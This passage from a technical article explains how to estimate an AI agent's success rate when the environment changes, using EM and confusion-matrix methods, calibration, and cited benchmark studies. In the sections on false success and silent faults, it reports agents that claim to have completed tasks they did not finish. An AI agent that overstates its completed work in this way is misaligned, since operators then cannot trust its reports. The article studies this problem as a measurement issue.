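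L(r) = sum over runs of log[(r/b) × p + ((1−r)/(1−b)) × (1−p)]

The expression in square brackets is the denominator of the correction formula.

EM treats the missing grades as unobserved data. Step 2 fills in each missing grade with its current probability q, and step 3 picks the rate that best fits those filled-in grades, which is their average. To see why this can't lower the likelihood, consider a move from r to a new value r′. The probability of one run's signal changes by the factor

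q × (r′/r) + (1−q) × (1−r′)/(1−r)

This is a weighted average, and the logarithm of a weighted average is at least as large as the weighted average of the logarithms. Summing over N runs, with m as the mean of the q values, gives

L(r′) − L(r) ≥ N × [m × log(r′/r) + (1−m) × log((1−r′)/(1−r))]

The right-hand side is zero at r′ = r and largest at r′ = m, the value EM uses. The likelihood therefore rises in every round until m equals r. In the first round of the example, the inequality guarantees a gain of at least 0.075 per run, and the actual gain is 0.139.

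Alexandari and colleagues proved that EM can't stop at a local maximum of L(r) that isn't the global one, because L(r) is a sum of logarithms of linear functions and is therefore concave. Saerens and colleagues had warned in 2002 that this might happen. However, Saerens and Decaestecker point out that EM can get stuck if an estimate puts every case in one class. If r = 0, every corrected probability is 0 and so is their average, so the estimate stays at 0. An operator whose agent never failed in the source environment would have the same problem at r = 1, and should start from a rate slightly below 1.

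### The confusion-matrix method

The older method needs only one yes-or-no decision per run. Suppose the operator counts a run as a predicted success if its signal is good. Graded runs from A show that this rule flags 60% of successes and 10% of failures, and under label shift the same shares apply in B. If B's success rate is r, then

share of runs flagged = 0.60 × r + 0.10 × (1−r)

The rule flags 20% of runs in B, so r = (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.20, without iteration. With more than two classes, there is one such equation per class, and solving them means inverting the confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier makes each decision for each true class.

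Saerens and colleagues already described this as the standard method. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed a modern form, called black-box shift estimation, in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, though epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966. The paper proves that the estimate converges to the true class frequencies as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow, even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated. The classifier only needs an invertible confusion matrix, which with two classes means that it must predict success at different rates for runs that succeeded and runs that failed.

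Their bound on the squared error grows with the size of the shift and as the classifier gets worse at separating the classes, and it shrinks as either sample gets larger. In the two-class formula, the denominator measures this separation, 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. If it were 0.05, any random error in the share of flagged runs would cause an error 20 times as large in the estimated rate.

The same reasoning gives a test for whether the success rate has changed. Lipton and colleagues show that, under label shift, class frequencies change if and only if the frequencies of the classifier's decisions change. An operator can therefore compare the predictor's outputs in the two environments with an ordinary two-sample test.

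### The 2002 experiments

Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods in the simulation described earlier, with 500 training cases of each class, test sets of 1,000 cases and ten repetitions. EM never took more than five rounds. The table gives averages for some of the test sets.

| True share of class 1 | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, confusion matrix | Accuracy, true rate |
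|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 91.7% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 86.8% | 87.0% |
| 80% | 77.3% | 73.9% | 89.5% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

EM's estimates were closer to the truth at both extremes, but both methods erred towards 50%. Correcting with EM's estimate still gave most of the accuracy that correcting with the true rate would have given.

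Part of the confusion matrix method's error probably arises because Saerens and colleagues measured the matrix on the training set, where a network is usually more accurate than on new cases. If the network had seemed perfect in training, the method would have applied no correction and reported the share of test cases assigned to class 1. For a network that is right 90.1% of the time on each class, that share is 17.9% when the true share is 10%, close to the 18.1% in the table. Alexandari and colleagues avoid this problem by using held-out data both to measure the confusion matrix and to calibrate the predictions that go into EM.

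Saerens and colleagues found similar results on three medical datasets. They trained classifiers on 50 cases of each class and tested them on sets in which one class made up 20%. EM estimated that share at 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disorders, while the confusion matrix method estimated 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5%. On the diabetes data, correcting the predictions with EM's estimate raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, and correcting them with the true rate raised it to 78.3%.

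They also proposed a likelihood-ratio test to decide whether to correct at all. It compares how well the data fit the estimated rate and the source rate:

test statistic = 2 × [L(estimated rate) − L(source rate)]

With two classes and no change in the rate, a large batch gives a statistic above 6.63 only 1% of the time. In the simulation, the test was significant at that level in all ten repetitions whenever the frequencies had changed, and in none when they had not. In the running example, 50 ungraded runs with B's signal mix give a statistic of 27.5. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the success rate falls from 80% to 70%, the operator needs about 400 ungraded runs for a 50% chance of a significant result at the 1% level.

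### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

EM calculates a likelihood ratio for each run by dividing the odds of the predictor's output by the source odds, so if the outputs are wrong, the ratios are wrong too. Suppose the predictor's odds in A are all twice as high as they should be. It then outputs 0.98 for good signals, 0.89 for mixed ones and 0.57 for bad ones, instead of 0.96, 0.80 and 0.40. AUROC is still 0.825, but EM assigns mixed signals a ratio of 2 instead of 1, which makes them count as evidence of success.

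If the operator runs EM on this predictor in B, with a source rate of 80%, the estimate settles at 53% instead of the correct 20%. In A, where nothing has changed and 80% of runs succeed, the estimate climbs to 100%.

Alexandari and colleagues identified this second problem and found a partial remedy, which is to define the source rate as the predictor's average output on source data instead of the observed class frequency. They proved that EM returns the source rate when nothing has changed only if the rate is defined this way. In the example, the average output in A is 87%. With that as the source rate, EM returns 87% in A, so it at least detects no change there, and 27% in B. The corrected probability for a good signal in B is then 0.73, which is still above the true value of 0.60 but much closer to it than the uncorrected 0.98.

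Alexandari and colleagues tested both choices on a classifier that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic damage. In the source data, 73% of the eyes were healthy, and they created test sets with 50% or 90% healthy eyes. When they calibrated the classifier with temperature scaling and defined the source frequencies by counting labels, EM lowered accuracy by about 65 points on the first test set and by more than 91 on the second. When they defined the frequencies by averaging predictions, EM raised accuracy by about 2 points on both.

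A better remedy is to remove the bias before running EM. Temperature scaling can't do this, so Alexandari and colleagues added a constant for each class, a method they called bias-corrected temperature scaling. For a success predictor, this is the Platt scaling described earlier. Its intercept makes the average prediction equal the observed success rate on the graded runs, so the two definitions of the source rate agree. On the retina data, EM then raised accuracy by 3.6–4.7 points with either definition.

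Alexandari and colleagues also compared EM with black-box shift estimation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each method 8,000 labelled and 8,000 unlabelled images, and changed the class frequencies drastically. The table shows the median squared error, in thousandths, of the estimated ratios of new to old class frequencies. The version of black-box shift estimation in the table averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its decisions.

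| Calibration before estimating | EM | Black-box shift estimation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.22 | 1.04 |

Calibration barely affected black-box shift estimation, but it improved EM enough to make it the better of the two methods. Temperature scaling alone hardly helped, although it reduced ECE on unshifted data from 2.7% to about 1%. A low ECE therefore does not show that a predictor's outputs are good enough for EM. In these experiments, log-likelihood on held-out source data better predicted how much a calibration method would help.

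### When the two methods converge to the right answer

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, explained these results by proving that the maximum-likelihood estimate, which EM computes, converges to the true frequencies under label shift if the predictor is calibrated on the source and its confusion matrix is invertible. Calibration requires only that the predictor be right on average across the cases that get the same output, so it doesn't have to be the best possible predictor.

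For a calibrated success predictor, invertibility only requires that the output varies between runs. The constant predictor from the first section, which outputs the base rate for every run, is perfectly calibrated but fails this condition. Correcting its output for any estimate r gives r for every run, so EM stays at its starting estimate and shows no change in the success rate. The confusion-matrix formula gives zero divided by zero.

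Garg and colleagues also split EM's error into two parts. The first comes from having a limited number of ungraded runs, and shrinks with the square root of that number. The second comes from miscalibration, and more ungraded runs don't reduce it. An operator with the miscalibrated predictor above would still get 53% from a million ungraded runs in B. Reducing this second part requires better calibration, which takes more graded runs from the source environment. Both parts are larger when the predictor is worse at separating successes from failures.

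According to the same analysis, the confusion-matrix method works even when outputs are poorly calibrated because it effectively replaces each output with the observed success rate among source runs that received the same decision. This crude calibration makes the method less precise because it discards all differences between runs with the same decision. When Garg and colleagues applied maximum likelihood to only these crudely calibrated outputs, it performed about as badly as black-box shift estimation. With finer calibration, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower.

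The loss is smaller in the running example. With 200 ungraded runs from B, EM's estimate has a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. The standard error of the confusion-matrix estimate is 5.7 points if only good signals count as predicted successes. If the operator uses the usual cutoff of 50% on the outputs from A, mixed signals also count as predicted successes, and the standard error rises to 7.1 points.

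### How well EM holds up in larger tests

Saerens and colleagues tested only two-class problems, on a small scale. Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020) ran a much larger test in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, after EM had failed to help in their work on document review. They used Reuters news stories on 37 topics. For the two-class experiments, they trained classifiers to separate one topic from the rest, with random class frequencies in both the training and test sets. They did this 18,500 times for each type of classifier.

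The result again depended on calibration. For classifiers with Platt scaling, EM reduced the error in the estimated frequencies by 43.5% on average, compared with counting the classifier's decisions, and reduced the Brier score by about 30%. For classifiers without it, EM increased the error in the frequencies by 72.7% against the same baseline and increased the Brier score by about 7%. An operator with an uncalibrated predictor would therefore have done better not to use EM.

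EM's benefit also disappeared as the number of classes grew. Even with calibrated classifiers, it increased the error in the estimated class frequencies by 12.7% with five classes, 50.4% with ten and 251% with 37. Esuli and colleagues recommend EM only for calibrated classifiers, at most about five classes, and large shifts. A success predictor has two classes, which favours EM, and success rates can shift a lot between agent environments. When the shift is small, noise in the estimate can outweigh the smaller gain from correcting it. This may be why accuracy in the 2002 simulation fell from 87.0% to 86.9% when EM corrected for a change that had not happened.

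Saerens and Decaestecker agree that calibration is essential. They also note that EM sometimes adjusts too far, and ask whether stopping it early would help. Stopping early would be risky for a success predictor. In the running example, stopping after five rounds gives an estimate of 28% instead of 20%, and the error would be larger with a weaker predictor because EM would converge more slowly.

### Updating one case at a time

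Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, propose an alternative called LEIP, which avoids repeated rounds:

1. Select the cases in which the classifier is most confident, and count the classes it assigns to them. These counts give a first estimate of the frequencies.
2. Go through the remaining cases from most to least confident. Correct each one for the current estimate, add its most likely class to the counts, and update the estimate.
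3. Correct all the original predictions for the final estimate and count the most likely classes once more.

LEIP counts only the most likely class instead of averaging probabilities, so it should depend less on exact calibration. In tests on CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, it had a lower error than EM in all 36 comparisons that used a calibration method with full bias correction. In a typical CIFAR-10 comparison, the mean squared error was 0.00057 for LEIP, 0.00123 for EM and 0.00147 for a refined version of black-box shift estimation.

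The results were weaker without bias correction. With temperature scaling on MNIST, EM beat LEIP in all nine comparisons. On CIFAR-10, with no calibration and the most extreme shifts, the confusion-matrix method had less than half the error of either EM or LEIP. Although LEIP has a weaker calibration requirement than EM in theory, it needed the same bias correction to do well.

LEIP's other assumption is that most cases receive high confidence and that the classifier is almost always right about them. This is realistic for handwritten digits but suits success predictors poorly. In environment B, a confidence threshold of 0.9 would select only the runs with a good signal, and the predictor from A would classify all of them as successes. The first estimate would be 100%, and no correction could change it, although only 60% of those runs succeed. Zhang and colleagues' rule for choosing the threshold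 would set it at 0.60 here, which would select every run and give a first estimate of 50%.

They also question how useful a good estimate of the frequencies is. When they used the estimates to correct individual predictions, accuracy rose slightly under the most extreme shifts, but the share of each class that the classifier recognized, averaged across classes, fell markedly. Some fall is expected, because a correct adjustment makes a classifier less likely to predict rare classes. This matters less to an operator who needs accurate probabilities of success than to someone who wants to find every example of a rare class.

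### Small batches and weak predictors

An ungraded run provides less information about the success rate than a graded one, and how much less depends on the predictor. In the running example, each ungraded run in B provides 28% as much information as a graded run, so an operator needs about 179 ungraded runs to match the precision of 50 graded ones.

That predictor has an AUROC of 0.825, while the stated confidence of the customer-service agents that Oh and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.523 and 0.685. The table shows what these AUROCs mean at a true success rate of 20%. For simplicity, the last three rows assume that scores are either high or low, and that high scores are as common among successes as low scores are among failures.

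| AUROC | Standard error with 200 ungraded runs | Ungraded runs as informative as 50 graded runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.825 (running example) | 5 points | 179 |
| 0.685 | 9 points | 543 |
| 0.60 | 18 points | 1,925 |
| 0.523 | 77 points | about 37,000 |

At an AUROC of 0.523, the estimate is useless, because in more than half of all batches of 200 runs it would be 0% or 100%. Even at 0.60, an operator would do better to grade 50 runs than to collect 1,000 ungraded ones. Ungraded runs save money only if the agent would have made them anyway in ordinary use.

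Weak predictors also slow EM down. Near the answer, each round closes 28% of the remaining gap in the running example, but only 2.6% with the predictor whose AUROC is 0.60. With that predictor, EM needs more than a hundred rounds to move from 80% to within a point of 20%. An operator who stops when the estimate changes by less than two points would stop after the first round, at 78%. With a one-point threshold, they would stop at about 45%. Esuli and colleagues stopped only when the change fell below one in a million, or after 1,000 rounds.

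Saerens and colleagues concluded that the size of the new dataset hardly mattered. With a true share of 20% and a network trained on 1,000 cases, EM's estimates over ten repetitions averaged 22.0% from 1,000 test cases and 22.7% from 100. But averaging cancels most of the random error, and an operator has only one batch. With 50 ungraded runs from B, the standard error is 10.7 points even for the good predictor in the running example, compared with 5.7 if the operator grades the same runs. When bad signals are at least six times as common as good ones, as they are in about 3% of batches of that size, EM estimates a success rate of zero, which makes every corrected probability zero too.

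The number of graded runs from the source environment also limits precision. Suppose the operator has 200 graded runs from A. Only about 40 are failures, so the estimate that 10% of failures have a good signal has a standard error of 4.7 points. Because most runs in B fail, this error is the main reason the confusion-matrix estimate would have a standard error of 7.7 points even with unlimited ungraded runs. When an agent is about to move to a harder environment, additional graded failures from the old one therefore improve the estimate more than additional graded successes.

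An operator can also grade some runs in the new environment and use EM to fill in only the missing grades. With a well-calibrated predictor like the one in the example, 50 graded and 200 ungraded runs from B give a standard error of 3.9 points, about the same as 106 graded runs would give on their own.

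## When the assumption behind the correction fails for agents

Prior correction, EM and the confusion-matrix method all assume label shift, which is rarely exactly true. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLSbench* that even disease outbreaks, the textbook example, can break the assumption. During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of people with the disease changed, but so did treatments, the ages of infected people and the virus.

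### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Besides label shift, two other kinds of change can alter an agent's success rate. Under covariate shift, the agent gets different tasks, but the chance of success given the evidence, P(y | x), stays the same. Label shift does change P(y | x), but it multiplies every run's odds by the same number, so a formula can undo the change. Concept shift here means a change in P(y | x) that no such formula can undo.

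Suppose an operator uses the predictor from environment A on a batch of ungraded runs with the same signal mix as environment B in the running example (20% good, 30% mixed and 50% bad).

| Kind of shift | What stays the same | Success rate this batch implies | Right output for a good signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | How successes look, and how failures look | 20% | 0.60 |
| Covariate shift | The chance of success given the signal | 63.2% | 0.96 |
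| Concept shift | Neither | Could be anything | Could be anything |

Under covariate shift the predictor is already right, and a correction would make it wrong. The ungraded runs are identical in all three cases, so the operator can't tell from the signals which case applies. Garg and colleagues pointed out in their 2020 analysis of label shift that different assumptions can fit the same observations and call for different actions.

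Label shift suits problems where the outcome causes the evidence, as in diagnosis. Lipton and colleagues contrast it with covariate shift, which suits problems where the evidence causes the outcome. Agents don't fit either description well, because an agent's commands help cause the outcome, but the task's difficulty affects both how a run looks and whether it succeeds. Lipton and colleagues note that neither assumption holds when an unobserved variable affects both the evidence and the outcome, although label shift may still be a good approximation.

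### Five reasons an agent's success rate might change

How good the approximation is depends on what the operator changed.

| Change | Do successes look as before? | Do failures look as before? |
|---|---|---|
| Same task types in a different mix | Only if successes look alike across types | Only if failures look alike across types |
| Tighter step limit | Partly: only the quicker ones remain | No: some are promising runs cut short |
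| Stricter grader | Roughly, if the grader rejects runs regardless of signal | No: some would have passed before |
| Stronger model | Often not | Often not |
| Harder tasks | Possibly | Often not |

A change in the mix of tasks can be label shift or covariate shift, depending on what information the predictor uses. In the InterCode experiments, the largest model succeeded on 71.3% of SQL tasks and 33.5% of Bash tasks. An operator who runs equal numbers of both gets an overall success rate of 52.4%, which falls to 37.3% if nine in ten tasks are Bash. A predictor that outputs 71.3% for every SQL task and 33.5% for every Bash task is still perfectly calibrated after this change, but prior correction would lower its outputs to 57% and 21%.

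EM would do even worse, estimating a success rate of zero. Under label shift, 30% of the tasks would be SQL even if every run had failed, but only 10% are. The correction would be right for a predictor that can't tell the task types apart, as long as successful runs give the same signals in both types and so do failed runs. If the predictor does know the type, the operator should leave its estimates uncorrected or correct each type separately.

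A tighter step limit turns some successes into failures. Until the agent runs out of steps, these runs look like the successes they would have been under the looser limit. A predictor that uses the whole record can detect that the agent never submitted an answer. That evidence isn't available to a predictor applied halfway through the run, and the Action Representation Probe described earlier deliberately excludes the submit command.

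A stricter grader changes the grades but not the agent's behavior. Suppose the grader in A starts to reject three quarters of the runs it used to accept, regardless of their signals. The success rate falls from 80% to 20%, but EM still estimates 80% because the signals haven't changed. Even if the operator knows the new rate, the formula gives a run with a good signal a 0.60 chance of success, when the true chance is 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24.

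A change this large is possible. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites work on customer-service tasks by Hongliu Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that 27–78% of the runs a benchmark counted as successes broke the required procedure. If a grader began to reject such runs, an 80% success rate would fall to between 18% and 58%.

A stronger model usually raises the success rate, but it may also express confidence differently. Advani studied false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a task although the database shows that it hasn't. On τ²-bench, false successes made up 13% of failures for one model family and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A predictor that relies on the agent's closing message would therefore be much better at detecting one model's failures than another's. A probe of internal activations usually needs retraining because a new model has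 different activations. Cao audited a predictor on coding agents and found that some calibration gaps persisted even after correction with the true success rate.

Harder tasks can produce new kinds of failure. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in four domains by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 variants and Claude models and used a language model to classify the failures. As tasks got longer, planning and memory errors came to dominate. An agent that has forgotten a constraint may break it and still be confident that it completed the task correctly.

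Advani found more false success on easier tasks, where agents claimed to have finished after very little exploration, so harder tasks don't always make failures less visible. The environment also mattered. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline domain and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where a simulated user can check the result independently.

Advani's counts show how much this could matter to an operator who moves a predictor from telecom to retail. The success rate falls only from 89% to 78%. Suppose every successful run ends with the agent claiming completion, and the predictor uses only this claim. In telecom, 99.6% of the runs that claim completion are real successes. Correcting for the lower success rate gives an estimate of 99.0% in retail, but the true figure is about 88%. These runs therefore fail about 12 times as often as the correction predicts.

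### An error that ungraded runs cannot reveal

In the running example, suppose that B still has a success rate of 20% and that successful runs give each signal with the same probability as in A. Failed runs, however, now look more successful, giving good, mixed and bad signals with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 instead of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

Good signals now make up 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 36% of all runs. The confusion-matrix formula, which still assumes that 10% of failures have a good signal, gives

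r = (0.36 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.52

EM also gives 52%. The table compares the actual numbers in 1,000 runs with those the fitted model implies.

| Signal | Actual successes | Actual failures | Actual total | Fitted successes | Fitted failures | Fitted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 120 | 240 | 360 | 312 | 48 | 360 |
| Mixed | 60 | 240 | 300 | 156 | 144 | 300 |
| Bad | 20 | 320 | 340 | 52 | 288 | 340 |

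The totals match exactly, and they are all the operator can observe without grading. But the model implies that 312 of the 360 runs with a good signal succeeded, which gives them a corrected success probability of 0.87. Only 120 of them succeeded, so the true rate is 0.33.

The fit is perfect because the new failures are statistically identical to a mix of 40% old successes and 60% old failures. So 320 of the 800 failures look like successes, and both methods count them as successes along with the 200 real ones. In general, if the true success rate is r and a share c of failures looks like successes, both methods estimate the rate as r + (1 − r) × c.

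More ungraded runs don't help. Even if successes still look as they did in A, the same totals fit any success rate from 0% to 60%, depending on how failures look.

The faulty correction is still better than none here. Mean confidence in B is 72% without it and 52% with it, while the true success rate is 20%. The operator who pays $10 to finish a run and earns $40 from a success would profit most by finishing only the runs with a good signal, making $1,200 per 1,000 runs. Using the EM estimate, the operator also finishes the runs with a mixed signal and makes $600. Using the uncorrected probabilities, the operator finishes every run and loses $2,000.

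Lipton and colleagues suggest a way to check the label-shift assumption without new labels. The operator reweights the graded source runs to match the estimated success rate, then compares them with the ungraded target runs. If the difference is too large to be chance, the assumption is wrong. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) uses similar reasoning. If the data still differ after adjusting for how common the disease is, something else must have changed too.

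A remaining difference is good evidence against label shift, but finding no difference doesn't support the assumption. In this example, mixed signals appear in 30% of runs under any label shift, so a batch with 45% would show that the assumption was violated. The batch above has exactly 30%, so it passes the check. The medical method also compares image features from separate networks. An operator could similarly compare run lengths or tool calls, but this would help only if the misleading failures differed from real successes in those respects.

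Agreement between EM and the confusion-matrix method doesn't show that the label-shift assumption holds, either. Garg and colleagues showed in 2020 that both methods estimate the class frequencies that make the source data reproduce the target data. Both rely on the label-shift assumption, so when it's wrong they can give the same wrong answer.

Grading runs can expose the problem quickly. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) notes that detecting concept shift requires labels from the target. If an operator grades 20 random runs from B and 4 succeed, the estimate of 52% is hard to defend, because a true success rate of 52% would produce 4 or fewer successes in only about 1 in 280 such samples.

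But checking the success rate alone isn't enough. An operator who knows the rate is 20% and applies the formula would still assign runs with a good signal a confidence of 0.60 instead of 0.33. To find this error, the operator has to compare signals among runs with the same outcome. Of 50 graded runs from B, about 40 fail, and about 12 of those failures have a good signal. Under label shift, the expected number is 4, and 12 or more would occur in only about one in 2,600 samples.

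*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) turns this comparison into a formal test. The test uses labelled data from both environments and shuffles the environment names among cases with the same outcome. Under label shift, shuffling makes no systematic difference. If the real data differ between environments more than nearly all the shuffled versions do, the test rejects label shift.

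They also measure the size of each change by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The total change is the change in the mix of signals plus the average change in the chance of success given the signal. For the move from A to this version of B, the total is 0.97. The change in the mix of signals accounts for only 0.06 of that, and it is the only part that ungraded runs show.

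### Silent and loud faults

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated customer-support desk to show that some failures are much harder to see than others. A scripted agent handles each request correctly, and a program then introduces one fault into a copy of the run. A fault is loud if the customer ends up with the wrong refund or escalation, and silent if that result is still right, for example when the agent refunds the correct amount without first checking that the customer is eligible.

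Mohammadi had the same 14-billion-parameter model judge 400 runs in two ways. In one, it read only the request and the final reply. In the other, it read every step and had instructions to check each one.

| Runs | Flagged by the reply-only judge | Flagged by the step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|
| 125 with loud faults | 84% | 98% |
| 175 with silent faults | 45% | 77% |
| 100 without faults | 33% | 0% |

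The reply-only judge also flags many correct runs, so its 84% and 45% are too high as measures of how well it detects faults. Mohammadi therefore compared faulty runs with the correct runs they came from. A loud fault raised the chance of a flag by 39.3 percentage points, and a silent one by only 4.8. Four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them.

These figures imply that an estimate could be badly wrong. Suppose an operator calibrates the reply-only judge where all failures are loud, then uses it where all failures are silent and 20% of runs succeed. A silent fault raises the flag rate only about an eighth as much as a loud one, so the confusion-matrix method would count 88% of the failures as successes and estimate a success rate of 90%. The step-checking judge's better evidence would lower the estimate to 38%, which is still nearly twice the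 true rate.

The experiment covers one simulated desk, two small models and artificial faults. Mohammadi also ran the 14-billion-parameter model as the agent 60 times, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13 runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge had flagged 44 of 50 artificial early stops but only 6 of these 13. In the other 7, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read like a resolution. The sample is small, but the judge's high detection rate on artificial early stops did not carry over to the agent's own.

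### Moving an error limit from easy questions to hard ones

Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, measured what happens when an operator applies a confidence threshold from an easier dataset to a harder one. They used reasoning questions, so the results apply to agents only by analogy. For each question, a model writes 16 solutions, and a separate reward model scores them. The system then takes a vote among the solutions' answers, weighted by score. Its confidence is the winning answer's share of the vote, and it gives that answer only if the share exceeds the threshold.

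The threshold limits the confident-error rate, the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. Questions it declines to answer don't count as errors. For a target of 10% and 200 labelled questions, Gu and colleagues choose the lowest threshold that allows at most 19 errors. This keeps the expected rate on new questions at or below 10% if those questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

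They set thresholds on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and used them on MATH, which contains competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy, GSM8K to MATH | Target | Confident-error rate on MATH | Difficulty factor | Score-behaviour factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73% to 72% | 5% | 4.3% | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73% to 72% | 10% | 7.3% | 1.07 | 0.73 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 87% to 62% | 5% | 15.0% | 2.93 | 1.14 |
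| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 87% to 62% | 10% | 26.1% | 2.93 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 91% to 59% | 5% | 34.1% | 4.58 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 91% to 59% | 10% | 40.9% | 4.58 | 1.06 |

The last two columns split the change in the confident-error rate into two factors. This rate is the share of answers that are wrong multiplied by the share of wrong answers that pass the threshold. The difficulty factor is how many times as often the model is wrong on MATH as on the other dataset. The score-behaviour factor is how many times as often a wrong answer passes the threshold. Under label shift, the score-behaviour factor would be 1 because wrong answers would have the same distribution of confidence scores on both datasets.

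For R1-Qwen-1.5B that factor is close to 1, so the lower accuracy explains nearly all of the excess errors, and an operator who knew the new accuracy could have predicted them fairly well. For Gemma-4-E4B at the 5% target, lower accuracy alone would have produced a confident-error rate of about 20%. The actual rate was 34.1% because the share of wrong answers that passed the threshold rose from about half on GSM8K to more than 80% on MATH.

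Gemma's score-behaviour factor looks misleadingly harmless at the 10% target because it had little room to rise. The model is wrong on only 9% of GSM8K questions, so the system could meet the target while answering almost everything, and nearly all wrong answers already passed the threshold.

The confidence scores of wrong answers can also change even when accuracy stays nearly the same. Moving from MATH to GSM8K raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by about three points, but wrong answers passed the confidence threshold 1.65 times as often, and the confident-error rate was 14.0% against a target of 10%.

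Gu and colleagues then set new thresholds with labelled MATH questions. With 25 labels and a 10% target, the confident-error rate fell from 26.1% to 8.4% for R1-Qwen-1.5B and from 40.9% to 6.1% for Gemma-4-E4B. The share of questions answered also fell, from 86% to 41% for R1-Qwen-1.5B and from 99% to 19% for Gemma-4-E4B.

R1-Qwen-1.5B slightly exceeded the target with 50 labels (11.6%) and 100 labels (11.3%). The smallest sample looks safest partly because of rounding. The method allows only 1 error in 25 questions (4%), but 4 in 50 (8%) and 9 in 100 (9%).

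### Recalibrating with graded runs

An agent operator can do something similar by grading runs in the new environment and fitting the predictor to their outcomes. This doesn't require successes or failures to look the same as before. The next table shows what each method would output in the version of B with misleading failures, given enough runs to make random error negligible.

| Method | Good signal | Mixed signal | Bad signal | Mean |
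|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| EM or confusion matrix | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Correction with the true success rate | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Intercept fitted to graded runs | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Multiplier and intercept fitted to graded runs | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| True chance of success | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Fitting an intercept corrects the mean, but it shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, and here a good signal has also become weaker evidence of success. The multiplier in Platt scaling can account for this. Its best value is 0.53, so differences between signals count for about half as much, and with it every output is within about three percentage points of the true success rate.

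The main objection to this approach is cost. RLSbench (Garg et al.) notes that labelling data continually can be prohibitively expensive, and fitting more parameters takes more labels.

If label shift does hold in B, then with 50 graded runs the corrected probability for a good signal has a standard error of about 8 percentage points using the formula and 14 using Platt scaling. Platt scaling needs about 144 graded runs to match the formula's precision with 50. At the earlier price of $6.72 per run, the extra 94 runs would cost about $630.

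Correction can also help when the label shift assumption holds only roughly. The RLSbench experiments covered 560 pairs of source and target data. Class frequencies changed by different amounts across the pairs, and the appearance of each class often changed too. Garg and colleagues balanced the classes during training and then corrected the classifier for the estimated new frequencies. When frequencies had changed a lot, this often raised the accuracy of existing adaptation methods by 2–10 points. When they hadn't changed, it changed accuracy by less than half a point. But none of the datasets involved agents, and accuracy can improve while the probabilities are still far off, as in the EM row of the table.

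An operator who can grade only a few runs may do best to choose those with a high predicted chance of success, since the operator would otherwise accept them without review. Among 20 runs with a good signal in this version of B, the EM correction predicts about 17 successes, but the operator would find about 7. Grading these runs directly tests the probability the operator is about to act on, although it can't give the overall success rate.

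## What prior correction achieved on real agent runs

An audit that Cao published in September 2026 is the closest thing to a field test of prior correction on agents. Cao trained a predictor on the runs of nine coding agents, applied it to a tenth, and compared the predictor's confidence with the results before and after correcting for the tenth agent's true success rate. The correction removed about a quarter of the largest error in success predictions, but made almost no difference on average across the other agents.

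### The predictor and the stopping rule

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed the predictor in *EarlyEval* to make benchmarks cheaper to run. One pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, cost $715 to $935 with the three frontier models they priced. Their method stops a run once its result seems clear and records the predicted result.

The predictor estimates success and failure separately, using a success head and a failure head. After each step, both heads use the same information, such as which commands the agent has run, what errors came back and how often it has repeated itself. Each head has its own decision trees and its own Platt scaling, so the two estimates needn't add up to 1. The run stops early, as soon as either estimate reaches 0.95.

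Cao used 4,989 runs by ten agents and removed all features that compared the agent's work with the reference solution. The agents worked on the same 500 tasks, so the base rate changes only because the agent changes. The study therefore tests swapping the model, where the label shift assumption is doubtful. It can't show what happens when one agent moves to harder tasks.

Cao took the success rate used in the correction from the tenth agent's true results. An operator would have to estimate that rate, so the test was easier than real use in this respect.

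### What the correction changed

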